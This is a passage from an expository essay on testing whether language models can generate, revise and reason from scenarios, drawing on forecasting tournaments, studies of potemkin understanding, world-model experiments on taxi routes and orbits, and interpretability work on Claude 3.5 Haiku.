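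A current language model given the same starting point would have an unfair advantage, since its training data probably describe all three wars. Both could instead write scenarios about the next five years. If the examiner settled the matching rules and published the scenarios now, neither could benefit from hindsight.

### Where models stand against human forecasters

Forecasting tournaments already work this way, because participants submit their answers before anyone knows the outcome. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a series in which teams of AI programs (bots) compete with professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' scores against the professionals. A score of 0 means the two groups did equally well.

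| Season | Score of the bot team |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026) covers the spring, but its title also describes the summer result. The teams differed by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935, which means that two equally good teams would show a gap at least this large about 94 per cent of the time. This doesn't prove that the teams are equally good. Four of the ten professionals still did better than every bot, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the team of the ten best bots.

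Other results from 2026 are similar. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, in September an AI won one of Metaculus's seasonal cups for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its benchmark. He works with a company that makes such a system, but a year earlier he had written that models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

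The best forecasting bots combine models from several companies, which gather data and debate the answer. To test a change to a bot, developers rerun it on snapshots of old news and see whether its forecasts improve. After enough reruns, the bot may become tuned to those particular events, so new questions are a better test.

The results are hard to reconcile with Felin's claim that a language model can produce nothing useful about the future beyond what is in its training data. A critic could answer that the bots read current news, which may include what human experts expect. But the bots still have to turn conflicting reports into a probability, and the best ones now do this about as well as professionals.

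### Stories and probabilities

Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested whether models forecast better when they tell a story. The 464 Metaculus questions concerned the second half of 2024, after the cutoff dates that Lu lists for the 12 models. In one prompt, Lu asked directly for a probability. In the other, Lu asked for a script, set on the day the answer became known, in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss the event. Lu scored the results with the Brier score, the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50 per cent scores 0.25.

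| Model, on the main set of 334 questions | Direct | Story |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.181 | 0.235 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.180 | 0.269 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.192 | 0.187 |

Eleven of the 12 models did worse with the story on the main set, and ten did worse on a separate set of 130 questions. The prompt may be part of the reason, because it stated that the two forecasters are never wrong. With it, both Claude models gave about 50 per cent to events that happened 80 per cent of the time. The models are also from 2025 or earlier. The result is a good reason not to take a probability from a story, but it doesn't show that the stories were implausible.

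Lu also concludes that experts were far ahead of the models, but the large gap comes from comparing a median with an average. The experts' score of 0.0225 is a median over questions, while o3's 0.135 is an average (lower scores are better). The experts' average was 0.157 on the 157 questions they answered. This doesn't show that o3 was better, because it answered more questions.

### Why a good forecaster may write a poor set

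A forecaster can earn an excellent score without any idea of how an event would come about. Suppose a canal closes for more than a week in 2 per cent of years. Someone who says "2 per cent" every year, and who may be unable to name a single cause, has an expected Brier score of 0.02 × 0.98² + 0.98 × 0.02², or about 0.02, where a perfect score is 0. Another person may describe in detail how a grounding, an attack or a strike would close the canal but put the probability at 50 per cent, which gives a score of 0.25. The second person is a poor forecaster but would be more useful to a planner who has to prepare for a closure.

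A forecasting question also gives the forecaster the possibility to consider. Someone asked "Will Egypt raise its tolls by 2028?" only has to say how likely that is, while someone writing scenarios has to think of the toll rise first. Chandak and colleagues make a similar point about prediction markets, where most questions are yes-or-no or multiple choice. They argue that the most important events are often ones nobody had thought to list.

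Their own questions are more open, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine in July 2025. The model gives one answer y and a probability q that it is right. It then receives the score

1 − (1 − q)² if y is right, and −q² if y is wrong.

If the model gives its true chance of being right, p, its expected score is p². For a guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right, this is 0.0025, barely more than the 0 it would get for giving a probability of zero. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model on this score alone, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40 per cent of the time. When they added a full point for every right answer, the share fell to about 4 per cent. Rewarding only honest probabilities had made the model less likely to suggest unlikely possibilities, which a set of scenarios needs to include.

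The answers to even these questions are names or places, not courses of events. Chandak and colleagues left out long-form forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them. The tournament results can't show whether the bots can generate varied, plausible scenarios, because the bots may be good at weighing possibilities that people give them and still overlook others.

An examiner could test scenario writing and forecasting on the same future events. The model and a group of human planners would each write ten scenarios about how a subject might develop over the next two years, and the examiner would seal them. People who had not seen the scenarios would write yes-or-no questions about the same subject, which the model and the planners would answer with probabilities. After two years, the examiner would score the probabilities and check whether the sealed scenarios included what had happened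 and why. If the examiner repeated this with enough unrelated subjects, the results would show whether those who gave the best probabilities had also thought of the most events.

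## How to test whether a model can reason from its own scenarios

One way to test whether a model can reason from its own scenario is to ask what the scenario depends on, what would prevent it and what else would follow from it. Someone who understands a scenario can answer these what-if questions, which work best with unusual premises. A scenario that later comes true does not show that the model can reason about the situation, because the model may have borrowed it.

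An examiner can change a premise and ask the model to revise its scenarios, and experts can then say which revisions are right. Asking the model directly what a scenario depends on produces answers that are hard to mark. For the story of the grounded ship, a model may list the weather, the size of the ship and the number of tugs, but nearly any such list would be true.

### The changed-premise test

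1. The model writes a set of scenarios.
2. The examiner writes several new premises, each of which should affect some of the scenarios but not all.
3. At least two experts, working separately, mark which scenarios each premise should change and write down how. They finish before the model revises anything, because a fluent revision can persuade a reader that the change was necessary.
4. The model receives one scenario and one premise at a time, each pair in a new conversation, and revises the scenario only where the premise requires it.
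5. Raters who have not seen the experts' marks decide whether the events or causes have changed. New wording alone does not count.

If the experts disagree about a scenario, the examiner makes the premise more precise or leaves that scenario out of the score. A few premises, such as the repainted pilot boats, should be irrelevant to every scenario. It also helps to include scenarios written by people, because a model that revises those as well as its own is probably reasoning about the canal rather than relying on some feature of its own writing.

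### Ten Suez scenarios and a second channel

In this invented example, the new premise is that Egypt has opened a second channel along the whole length of the Suez Canal. One expert objects that Egypt would have to repay the cost and might raise its tolls, which would affect the scenario about tolls. The examiner therefore adds to the premise that foreign donors paid for the work.

| Scenario | Should it change? | Did the model change it? |
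|---|---|---|
| A grounded container ship stops all traffic for nine days | Yes | Yes |
| Two tankers collide and block the canal | Yes | Yes |
| A dredger sinks and closes the canal for two weeks | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic outgrows the single-lane stretches, and long queues drive carriers away | Yes | No |
| Attacks in the Red Sea send container lines round the Cape | No | Yes |
| Egypt raises its tolls and bulk carriers leave | No | No |
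| A pilots' strike halts traffic | No | Yes |
| A recession in Europe cuts imports from Asia | No | No |
| Hackers disable the traffic control system | No | No |
| European firms move their orders from Asia to Morocco | No | No |

The model revises three of the four scenarios that should change, so it makes 75 per cent of the needed changes. It wrongly revises two of the other six, so it leaves 67 per cent of the unaffected scenarios alone.

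A model can raise either figure at the expense of the other. One that rewrites every scenario makes all the needed changes but leaves none of the others alone, while one that never changes anything gets the opposite result. Combining the figures into one accuracy score doesn't solve this, because the tested model got seven of the ten scenarios right and a model that changed nothing would have got six. On average, a model that ignores the premise and rewrites a random share r of the scenarios makes r of the needed changes and leaves 1 − r of the others alone, so its two figures add up to 1. The tested model's figures add up to 1.42.

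Ten scenarios and one premise are still too few. A random choice of five scenarios would include at least three of the four correct ones 26 per cent of the time (66 of the 252 possible selections). The examiner needs perhaps ten premises to make chance an unlikely explanation.

The examiner should also check what each revision says. In the grounding scenario, the experts expect ships to use the other channel. If the model writes only that the tugs now work faster, it has changed the story without using the premise, and the revision should not count as correct. Mistakes can also suggest how the model reached its answers. The model missed the queue scenario, in which nothing blocks the canal and a reader has to work out that a second channel adds capacity. If it also wrote that the strike halts traffic in only one channel, it probably linked "halts traffic" with "second channel" without considering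 that the same pilots serve both.

### Twisted rules and harmless paraphrases

Experiments on simpler tasks have found both kinds of error. *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, a Science News article by Ananya, describes researchers who gave GPT-4 familiar problems with one rule changed. One problem was to add 27 and 62 in base nine, which uses only the digits 0 to 8, so the answer is 100 instead of 89. GPT-4 did better than chance on such sums but far worse than on ordinary addition. It often failed to make a change that the new rule required.

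Ananya also reports an experiment by Erik Arakelyan of the University of Copenhagen and his colleagues. Six models classified pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The researchers then took the pairs that each model had classified correctly and reworded the second sentence without altering its meaning, so the answers should have stayed the same. With sentences from outside the training data, models changed as many as 58 per cent of their decisions.

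Both results come from models of the GPT-4 generation or earlier, and a sum or a pair of sentences has far fewer parts than a scenario. Still, the results show that a test for one kind of error can miss the other.

### Updating a forecast after news

News often changes a premise in the real world. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) tests whether models respond to news as human forecasters do. The researchers matched yes-or-no Metaculus questions that had at least 100 forecasts each with news headlines, which gave 1,613 pairs. A model first rated how likely the event was, from 1 to 10, as of the day the question appeared. It then rated it again as of the day of the headline, with the headline in the prompt. The researchers compared the direction of the change (up, down or none) with that of the Metaculus crowd's forecast.

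The six models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, agreed with the crowd in 22 to 35 per cent of cases. Random guessing among three equally common answers would produce 33 per cent agreement. When the researchers asked three of the models only for the direction of the change, the largest of the three agreed with the crowd 49 per cent of the time. So models may be able to infer the direction of a change from a headline but express it poorly in numbers.

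The two larger models agreed with the crowd less often when they received every headline since the question appeared, rather than just one. In the direction-only version, the 7-billion-parameter model wrongly answered "up" in 278 cases where the crowd had not moved, compared with 221 with a single headline. In the changed-premise test, these errors would correspond to changing answers that the new premise should not affect.

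Yuan and colleagues conclude that models often get the direction right but move too little. This overstates how often the models get the direction right, since they agreed with the crowd less than half the time, and the method may exaggerate how little they move. A crowd that moves from 61 to 62 per cent counts as having gone up, but a model limited to ten steps may not be able to express so small a change. The crowd could also read everything published since the question appeared, while in the main test the model received one headline, which a program chose because it resembled a forecaster's comment.

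The experiment is weak evidence about current systems, because the bots that caught up with Metaculus's professional forecasters in summer 2026 use much larger models. It also measures agreement with a crowd, and a model could have a good reason to disagree. A better test for scenarios would be to ask the model which steps of the story the headline affects.

### The generative AI paradox

A model can also fail questions about a text it has just written. In one example from *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spend years sketching designs for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one. The paper hypothesizes that models learn to produce expert-like text without first acquiring the understanding that people need to do so. Nouha Dziri, one of its authors, told Ananya that for people "understanding is a prerequisite for the ability to generate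 the correct text". Dziri's claim is close to the premise that generating varied scenarios requires a theory, but it covers only people.

To state the hypothesis formally, let g be a score for generating answers to a task and u a score for understanding them. If a person and a model have the same g, the hypothesis predicts that

u(person) − u(model) > ε,

where ε is a reasonably large gap. It therefore concerns how models compare with people, and it can be true even if a model checks answers better than it writes them.

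The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets covering tasks such as dialogue, summaries and common sense. On ten datasets, at least one model was better than people at writing a correct answer but worse than people at picking the correct answer from a list. Both models showed this pattern on seven. How well the models picked answers depended heavily on the wrong options. On one summarising task, GPT-4 chose correctly every time when the wrong summaries were on unrelated subjects, but only 19 per cent of the time when they were subtly wrong.

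In a second experiment, the models wrote a passage and answered multiple-choice questions about it. For example, they wrote an article to fit a summary and then had to pick the best summary of it. Crowd workers who answered the same questions did better than the models. However, the researchers never tested people on passages those people had written themselves, and assumed that people would get nearly all such questions right. That seems reasonable for a short story, but less so for a long scenario with several actors and dates.

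Tests of newer models have mostly compared how well a model checks answers with how well it produces them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed the same pattern with real share prices and basketball scores, confirming figures for years in which they could not yet produce them. *UQ* (2025) likewise found that models' ability to check answers to hard questions grew faster than their ability to answer them.

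These results are good evidence against the idea that models generally write better than they check. They don't refute the hypothesis about people, because people didn't take the same tests and because recalling a share price is a different task from answering questions about a story.

Davidson and colleagues also continued training a model with a new answer to an old question. The model began to give the new answer, but when they asked whether each answer was correct, it often said yes to both. Changing a premise in a prompt may have a different effect from changing a fact by training, but an examiner can easily check. After the model has revised the grounding scenario, the examiner can start a new conversation that includes the revised premise and ask whether the grounded ship would stop all traffic.

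### Potemkin understanding

A model that explains a scenario well may still be unable to use the explanation. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked about its own line, it recognised that the words did not rhyme. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the villages that were supposedly only façades.

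Their argument starts from exams. A few questions are enough to test a person because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. In the paper's notation, an interpretation f sorts examples of a concept into valid and invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. A keystone S is a smallest set of questions such that any human interpretation that agrees with f* on S must be f*. A model has potemkin understanding if

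f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f*.

If models misunderstand concepts in ways that people never do, passing an exam for people proves little about them.

Mancoridis and colleagues used the definition of a concept as the keystone. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. Each model then judged examples of the concepts it had defined correctly, wrote its own examples of them under set conditions and edited others. In a separate test, each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged whether what it had written was an example. The table shows the share of wrong answers for four of the models. The last column shows how often a model's judgement contradicted what it had meant to write.

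| Model | Judging examples | Writing examples | Editing examples | Disagreement with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 7% |

The paper scales the figures in the first and last columns so that guessing scores 1, which doubles them. A critical post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, complains that the doubling makes the results look worse. Of the figures for judging, writing and editing, the paper had scaled only those for judging. The post halves all three, so it understates the error rates for writing and editing.

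The post's other objections are stronger. Students often memorise a definition without being able to apply it, so a definition is a poor keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated this and ran a simulation in which a model also had to judge several examples correctly to pass. Its later answers were only modestly better under this stricter test. The post also points out that nobody measured how often people who can define these concepts misapply them. The paper only gives examples of mistakes that people would supposedly not make. Its formal definition is also very strict, because a single wrong answer makes f differ from f*. A poet who miscounts one syllable would therefore have potemkin understanding.

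In another of the paper's tests, models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded the answers. About 31 per cent of the time, the model either graded an answer wrongly or correctly marked one as wrong. In the published example, the model says that two people are third cousins if the grandfather of one's father and the grandfather of the other's mother were brothers. This is right, but the model then rejects it. The grading mistake may reflect a slip in counting generations more than a false idea of what a cousin is.

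### Newer models and their own answers

No one seems to have published a re-run of the test of defining and applying concepts on newer models. The closest follow-up, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), examines whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. It gave ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 12 tests on 491 concepts. In one test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the correct answer, then had to solve it.

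On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, models averaged 0.89 when judging examples they had written to be valid and 0.67 when judging examples they had written to be invalid. GPT-5 scored 0.96 and 0.91, respectively. A tendency to say yes may explain part of the difference, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they could not fully separate this tendency from real consistency. GPT-4o disagreed with itself most often in the 2025 study but came close to perfect agreement on several of the new tests, so the result depends heavily on the concepts and prompts.

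Agreement is also a poor substitute for correctness. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that more consistent models more often repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed, even after allowing for the models' scores on a medical exam (p = 0.036). With only ten models, this association could easily change, and within a single model, consistency did not predict which concepts caused mistakes. But it fits a 2025 result in which DeepSeek-R1 almost always agreed with itself but got half of the editing tasks wrong. The test needs experts because a model that endorses its own revised scenario may be repeating the mistake it made while revising.

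### Whether people pass

People sometimes fail these tests too. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), 142 people and 46 models took the same test of everyday causal reasoning, and small changes to the wording often led both to wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 got 90 per cent right and GPT-5.2 got 87 per cent, significantly more than the people. However, these two models' answers were worse predictors of which questions people would find hard. This is some evidence that models and people make different kinds of mistakes, even when the models make fewer.

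*Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) describes a small pilot in which at least three native speakers of each of eight languages answered questions about where things were, using only text and making no notes. On items that required a change of viewpoint, people scored zero in every language, and models also did very badly. Skipped questions were counted as wrong, so some participants may have given up on questions they could have solved by making notes. Few people would conclude from these scores that the participants didn't understand space.

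For the changed-premise test, human planners should therefore revise their own scenarios under the same premises and time limit. They too might miss the scenario about queues. If they made 80 per cent of the needed changes and left 90 per cent of the unaffected scenarios alone, the model in the example would be nearly as good as the planners at spotting what a premise changes, but much worse at recognising which scenarios it leaves unaffected.

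### No understanding, or understanding unreliably applied

A wrong revision may mean that the model cannot work out the consequence, or that it can but did not this time. The critics' premise that models have no theory requires the first explanation. The difference may matter less to a planner, who has to check an unreliable model's revisions in either case.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* tries to separate the two explanations for stories about what people know. 

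This 2026 paper compares how often models recognise a character's state of mind with how often they use it to predict or judge what the character does. On one set of stories, a Llama model recognised the state of mind 99.4 per cent of the time but answered only 27.5 per cent of the applied questions correctly. Across the models, the gap on these stories ranged from 21.0 to 71.9 percentage points. It was at most 8.5 points on a second set, and on a third, one model did better on one type of applied question. The researchers report that interventions such as asking for step-by-step reasoning could close part of the gap. If a prompt that adds no facts about the story leads to the right answer, the model must already have been able to work it out.

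An examiner can take a similar approach to the scenario about queues, which the model failed to revise, first repeating the request perhaps twenty times. A model that revises the scenario correctly in twelve of the runs can make the connection, but only unreliably. If it never revises the scenario correctly, the examiner can ask it to reason step by step, and then, as a last resort, ask whether the second channel affects the queues.

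That last question contains a hint, and a model that tends to agree will answer yes without working anything out. The examiner should therefore also ask whether the second channel affects the pilots' strike. A model that answers yes to both questions has only followed the hint. If it answers yes for the queues and no for the strike, with the right reason each time, it probably understands how the channel matters but failed to apply this when revising the scenario.

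## How to test whether a model of the situation lies behind the scenarios

A language model may revise a scenario correctly because its training data contain a similar case, or because it represents the parts of the situation and how events change them. Researchers call such a representation a world model. Polyscene, for example, works from a world model that people wrote by hand.

An examiner can look for a world model in the rules a language model writes down when asked, in how it handles new tasks, or in the numbers it computes while writing. Written rules are the easiest to check, but the model may not use them when it writes scenarios. New tasks show what a model can do, but a wrong answer can have several causes. The internal numbers can reveal the cause, but so far researchers have mostly studied them on short, simple tasks.

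### Asking the model to write the rules

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to turn written situations into formal games. Each game lists the players, the possible states of the situation, the actions open to each player, the probability of each next state given those actions, and what each player then observes. A program can run the game and find mistakes that a reader of a story might miss, such as probabilities that don't add up to 1.

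Nine of the situations were simple games with known rules, for which the researchers had written reference versions. Each model received each game three times, which gave 135 outputs. Of these, 134 ran and passed a strict check for internal errors, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. Average agreement with the reference across the 134 was 0.366 on a scale from 0 to 1.

To score agreement, a program first pairs up the players, states and actions of the two games, so that different names don't matter. It then compares what can happen within three steps of the start. Coverage is the share of the reference that the model's game reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's game that the reference supports. The score combines them:

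F1 = 2 × coverage × precision / (coverage + precision).

In an invented reference game, Egypt raises its tolls or keeps them, and a shipping line then stays or leaves. This game has six transitions, two for Egypt's choice and two for the line's choice after each of these. The table scores three attempts to reproduce it by counting transitions. (The real score also takes account of probabilities and end states.)

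| Attempt | Transitions | Also in the reference | Coverage | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lets Egypt cut its tolls as well | 9 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Leaves out the option of keeping the tolls | 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Has the line give notice before it leaves | 8 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

The last attempt gets the lowest score even though it only describes the same situation in more detail. Djaffal and colleagues found this problem when they tested their scoring method on ten simple settings with hand-written games. They expected nearly perfect scores, but three games scored between 0.68 and 0.78 because they branched more finely than the reference.

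### How to read the low agreement

| Model | Coverage | Precision | F1 | Exact matches out of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 9 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 1 |

Precision is lower than coverage for every model, so Djaffal and colleagues conclude that the models mostly added structure instead of omitting it. In one game that involves bids, Claude Opus 5 added bid levels, giving four where the reference has two, although the case ruled out invented amounts. Its game grew to 101 states, and a planner who used it would choose between strategies that don't exist in the real situation.

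However, coverage is also low, so by this measure the models missed more than half of the reference on average. A simpler comparison in the same paper counts shared features and gives coverage between 0.78 and 0.94, with an average F1 of about 0.72. These figures fit the conclusion about added structure better, but they also show that agreement depends heavily on how the program matches the games.

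The ranking is another reason for caution. Llama 3.3 was among the weakest models in Chen and colleagues' puzzles, but here it nearly equals GPT-5.6 Sol and is far ahead of Claude Opus 5. A model that writes the simplest possible game may do well because the references are simple too. Agreement varied more between games than between models, with averages from 0.095 to 0.634. When all five models differ from the same reference, there may be several reasonable ways to formalize the situation.

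The researchers switched off the models' reasoning for the games, which may have lowered the scores. The results were also unstable, even though the prompts were identical and the temperature was 0. All three outputs matched the reference in only 4 of the 45 combinations of model and game.

Planners' questions are closer to the paper's open-ended situations, which involve scarce resources or people with conflicting interests. The paper describes 11 of these, but its main results cover only nine, with three outputs from each of five models per situation, or 135 in total. According to the detailed tables, the researchers left out the other two to keep the numbers balanced after one of Claude's outputs was lost.

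Of these 135 outputs, 104 passed the check for internal errors, including all 54 from Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Four of the five models now mostly left things out, with coverage between 0.21 and 0.38, while Claude had a coverage of 0.72 and a precision of 0.45. In a separate comparison of one valid game per situation, Claude's games gave at least one player a choice in all 11 situations, while GPT-5.6 Sol's did so in only one. A game without choices can run without errors, but nobody could use it to work out what would happen if someone acted differently.

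No person has yet judged whether these games describe their situations well. Djaffal and colleagues plan to have annotators mark what each game must include, what it could plausibly include and what it must not include. All 135 outputs from the game track passed the automatic checklist they have used so far, so the checklist doesn't distinguish faithful games from poor ones.

The paper also tested whether naming a country changes the game. In one situation, a personnel department's support robot receives an anonymous complaint without evidence. When the setting was India, Llama's game allowed punishment two steps after the evidence. When the label was "USA (Native American)", the game took the same complaint through a chain of 16 states. This resembles the changed-premise test, with the country as a premise that perhaps should make no difference. But the researchers generated only one output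 for each version, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

A model could write a perfect game when asked but not use it to write scenarios. An examiner can test this by having a program list every course of events the game allows. If the model's scenarios often contain steps the game rules out, the model is probably not using the game's rules to write them.

### A street map inferred from taxi routes

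Another approach is to give a system tasks it can do well only if it has learned how a particular world works. Keyon Vafa, a researcher at Harvard, and his colleagues did this with the streets of Manhattan in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They took the start and end points of real taxi rides, generated routes between them, and trained small models to predict each turn. The models had the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model, but learned only from these routes.

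Vafa's team generated the routes as shortest paths, shortest paths with some noise, and random walks. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), who later studied the model trained on random walks, report in *World Modeling in Transformers* that it chose a possible turn 99 per cent of the time. But when Vafa's team drew a map from the turns that the models produced, it looked little like Manhattan. Performance also fell sharply when the team repeatedly forced the taxi to turn away from its destination. The team concluded that the models' implicit maps were incoherent.

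Beckmann and colleagues object that a driver with a perfect map also takes wrong turns after losing track of where they are. To find out whether the random-walk model had a faulty map or had lost track of its position, they examined its internal numbers. A simple program could read the taxi's position from these numbers with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of the intersections. A similar program found where a turn would lead in 89.2 per cent of cases, including intersections it had not been trained on.

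The researchers also tested whether the model used this information by changing its internal record of the taxi's position to another intersection, one turn from the destination. In 93 per cent of 200 cases, the model then chose the turn that would be correct from there. When they inserted a random intersection instead, it did so in 8 per cent of cases. The model therefore uses its internal map to choose turns, at least over a single move.

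Most of the model's mistakes came from misidentifying its current intersection. It represents more than 4,500 intersections in overlapping patterns, so when the signal for the true position is weak, noise can make another intersection seem more likely. The signal was weakest when a route was already long but still far from its destination, which was very rare in training but common in the tests. When the researchers kept strengthening the signal for the correct position, the share of rides without an impossible turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. Many forced detours still failed, although the share completed rose from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent.

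The reply applies only to the model that learned from random walks. The other two still had poor maps.

| Training routes | Intersections readable with 90% accuracy | Turns traced to the right intersection | Detours completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Shortest paths with noise | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |

Model size and training time can't explain this gap, because both were the same for the last two models in the table. Random walks include streets that the shortest paths skip, so they contain more information about the whole network. Most writing about shipping resembles the shortest paths, since it describes what happened and rarely every alternative. The result is a reason to test language models on events that people seldom write about, though taxi routes can't show that the models represent shipping poorly.

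### Planetary orbits without the law of gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines the same question in physics. Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be, but Isaac Newton's laws also explained their motion and applied to other problems, such as the path of a cannonball. The researchers asked whether a model trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's laws.

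They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a model with 109 million parameters on the positions of the planets. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small number of gravitational forces and had it predict the rest. According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

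where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The model's predictions were poor. A program that searches for a formula to fit the predictions found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. One formula made the force depend only on a single mass, through a cosine of a cosine. When the researchers gave a simple method the true masses, positions and speeds, the same program recovered Newton's law every time.

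The idea is to test what a system assumes when it has little data. Suppose a frog moves along five lily pads and calls out "left", "right" or "stay". If it starts on the first pad, "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both leave it on the second. In any new task that depends on the frog's position, a system that keeps track of the pads should treat these two sequences alike and treat sequences that end on different pads differently. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.48 for treating the same pad alike and 0.68 for telling different pads apart, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. Yet the next move it predicted as most likely was always possible.

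Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. When they trained a model to draw the board from the list of moves, it often got the pieces wrong but still drew a board with the correct set of possible next moves, which is all that predicting the next move requires. In a scenario, the equivalent would be getting right that ships can still leave a canal, but not why no new ones arrive.

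Beckmann and colleagues also found that the taxi model gives similar internal patterns to intersections with the same possible turns. But the model also had a good map, and the grouping made its mistakes less harmful, because a turn that is possible at the wrong intersection is often possible at the right one. A model can therefore group situations by what can happen next and still have a world model. Nobody has published a similar internal study of the orbit model, so that model may represent more than its force predictions show.

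### From small models to large language models

The title of MIT's news article on the orbit study, *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), is broader than the main experiments. The models in those experiments were trained only on orbits, games or movements along a line and, unlike large language models, never on physics textbooks. Vafa also told MIT that the study tests only whether models have progressed from prediction to a world model so far, not whether they can.

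The paper includes a small test of three large language models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt described a planet orbiting a sun and listed 450 positions, with a number for only ten of them. The models had to supply the missing numbers. All the numbers were strengths of the gravitational force, but the prompt left that out.

Someone who suspected this could solve the problem with a calculator. In the published example, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) when the number is 0.0000290767. The squared distance from the sun is 728.3, and multiplying it by the number gives 0.0212. Another of the given points has the same product, as Newton's law implies when the masses don't change. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is 656.5, so the missing number should be about 0.0212 / 656.5, or 0.0000323.

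Most of the models' answers were poor, and the formulas fitted to them were not Newton's law. All three models can surely state that law, so they failed either to recognise that it applied or to carry out the calculation for hundreds of positions. This is evidence that they don't use a theory reliably, but it doesn't show that they lacked one. The test also covered only five solar systems and used models from 2025. A test with newer models should let them run code, so that arithmetic errors aren't mistaken for a failure to recognise the law.

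Among the smaller models, those that did better on the tests of tracking the true state also tended to learn new tasks about the Othello board more easily. A planner needs this kind of transfer when a scenario depends on conditions that have not occurred before. But a failure on a new task doesn't show whether the system has no world model, has a faulty one or can't apply the one it has. To tell which, researchers have to examine its internal workings, as Beckmann's team did.

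### Alternatives that a model considers before it writes

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to express the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as a set of features, which are patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept. For example, one feature might be active when the text concerns Texas, and another when the model is about to write "rabbit".

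In a simple case, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas feature with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore used an intermediate fact that was in neither the prompt nor the answer, although it also used a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. This is a small what-if test of the model's internal processing, because changing one fact changed the conclusion that depended on it.

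Their study of rhyme is more relevant to variety. The prompt gave the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model answered with a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model tended to write a different line ending in "habit". Someone who read only the finished couplet couldn't tell that a second ending had been available.

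The researchers also inserted features for words the model had not considered, "green" or "rabbit", in 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended the line with the inserted word in 70 per cent of cases, and it often changed the earlier words to fit the new ending. It must therefore have used these features to prepare the line as well as to choose its last word.

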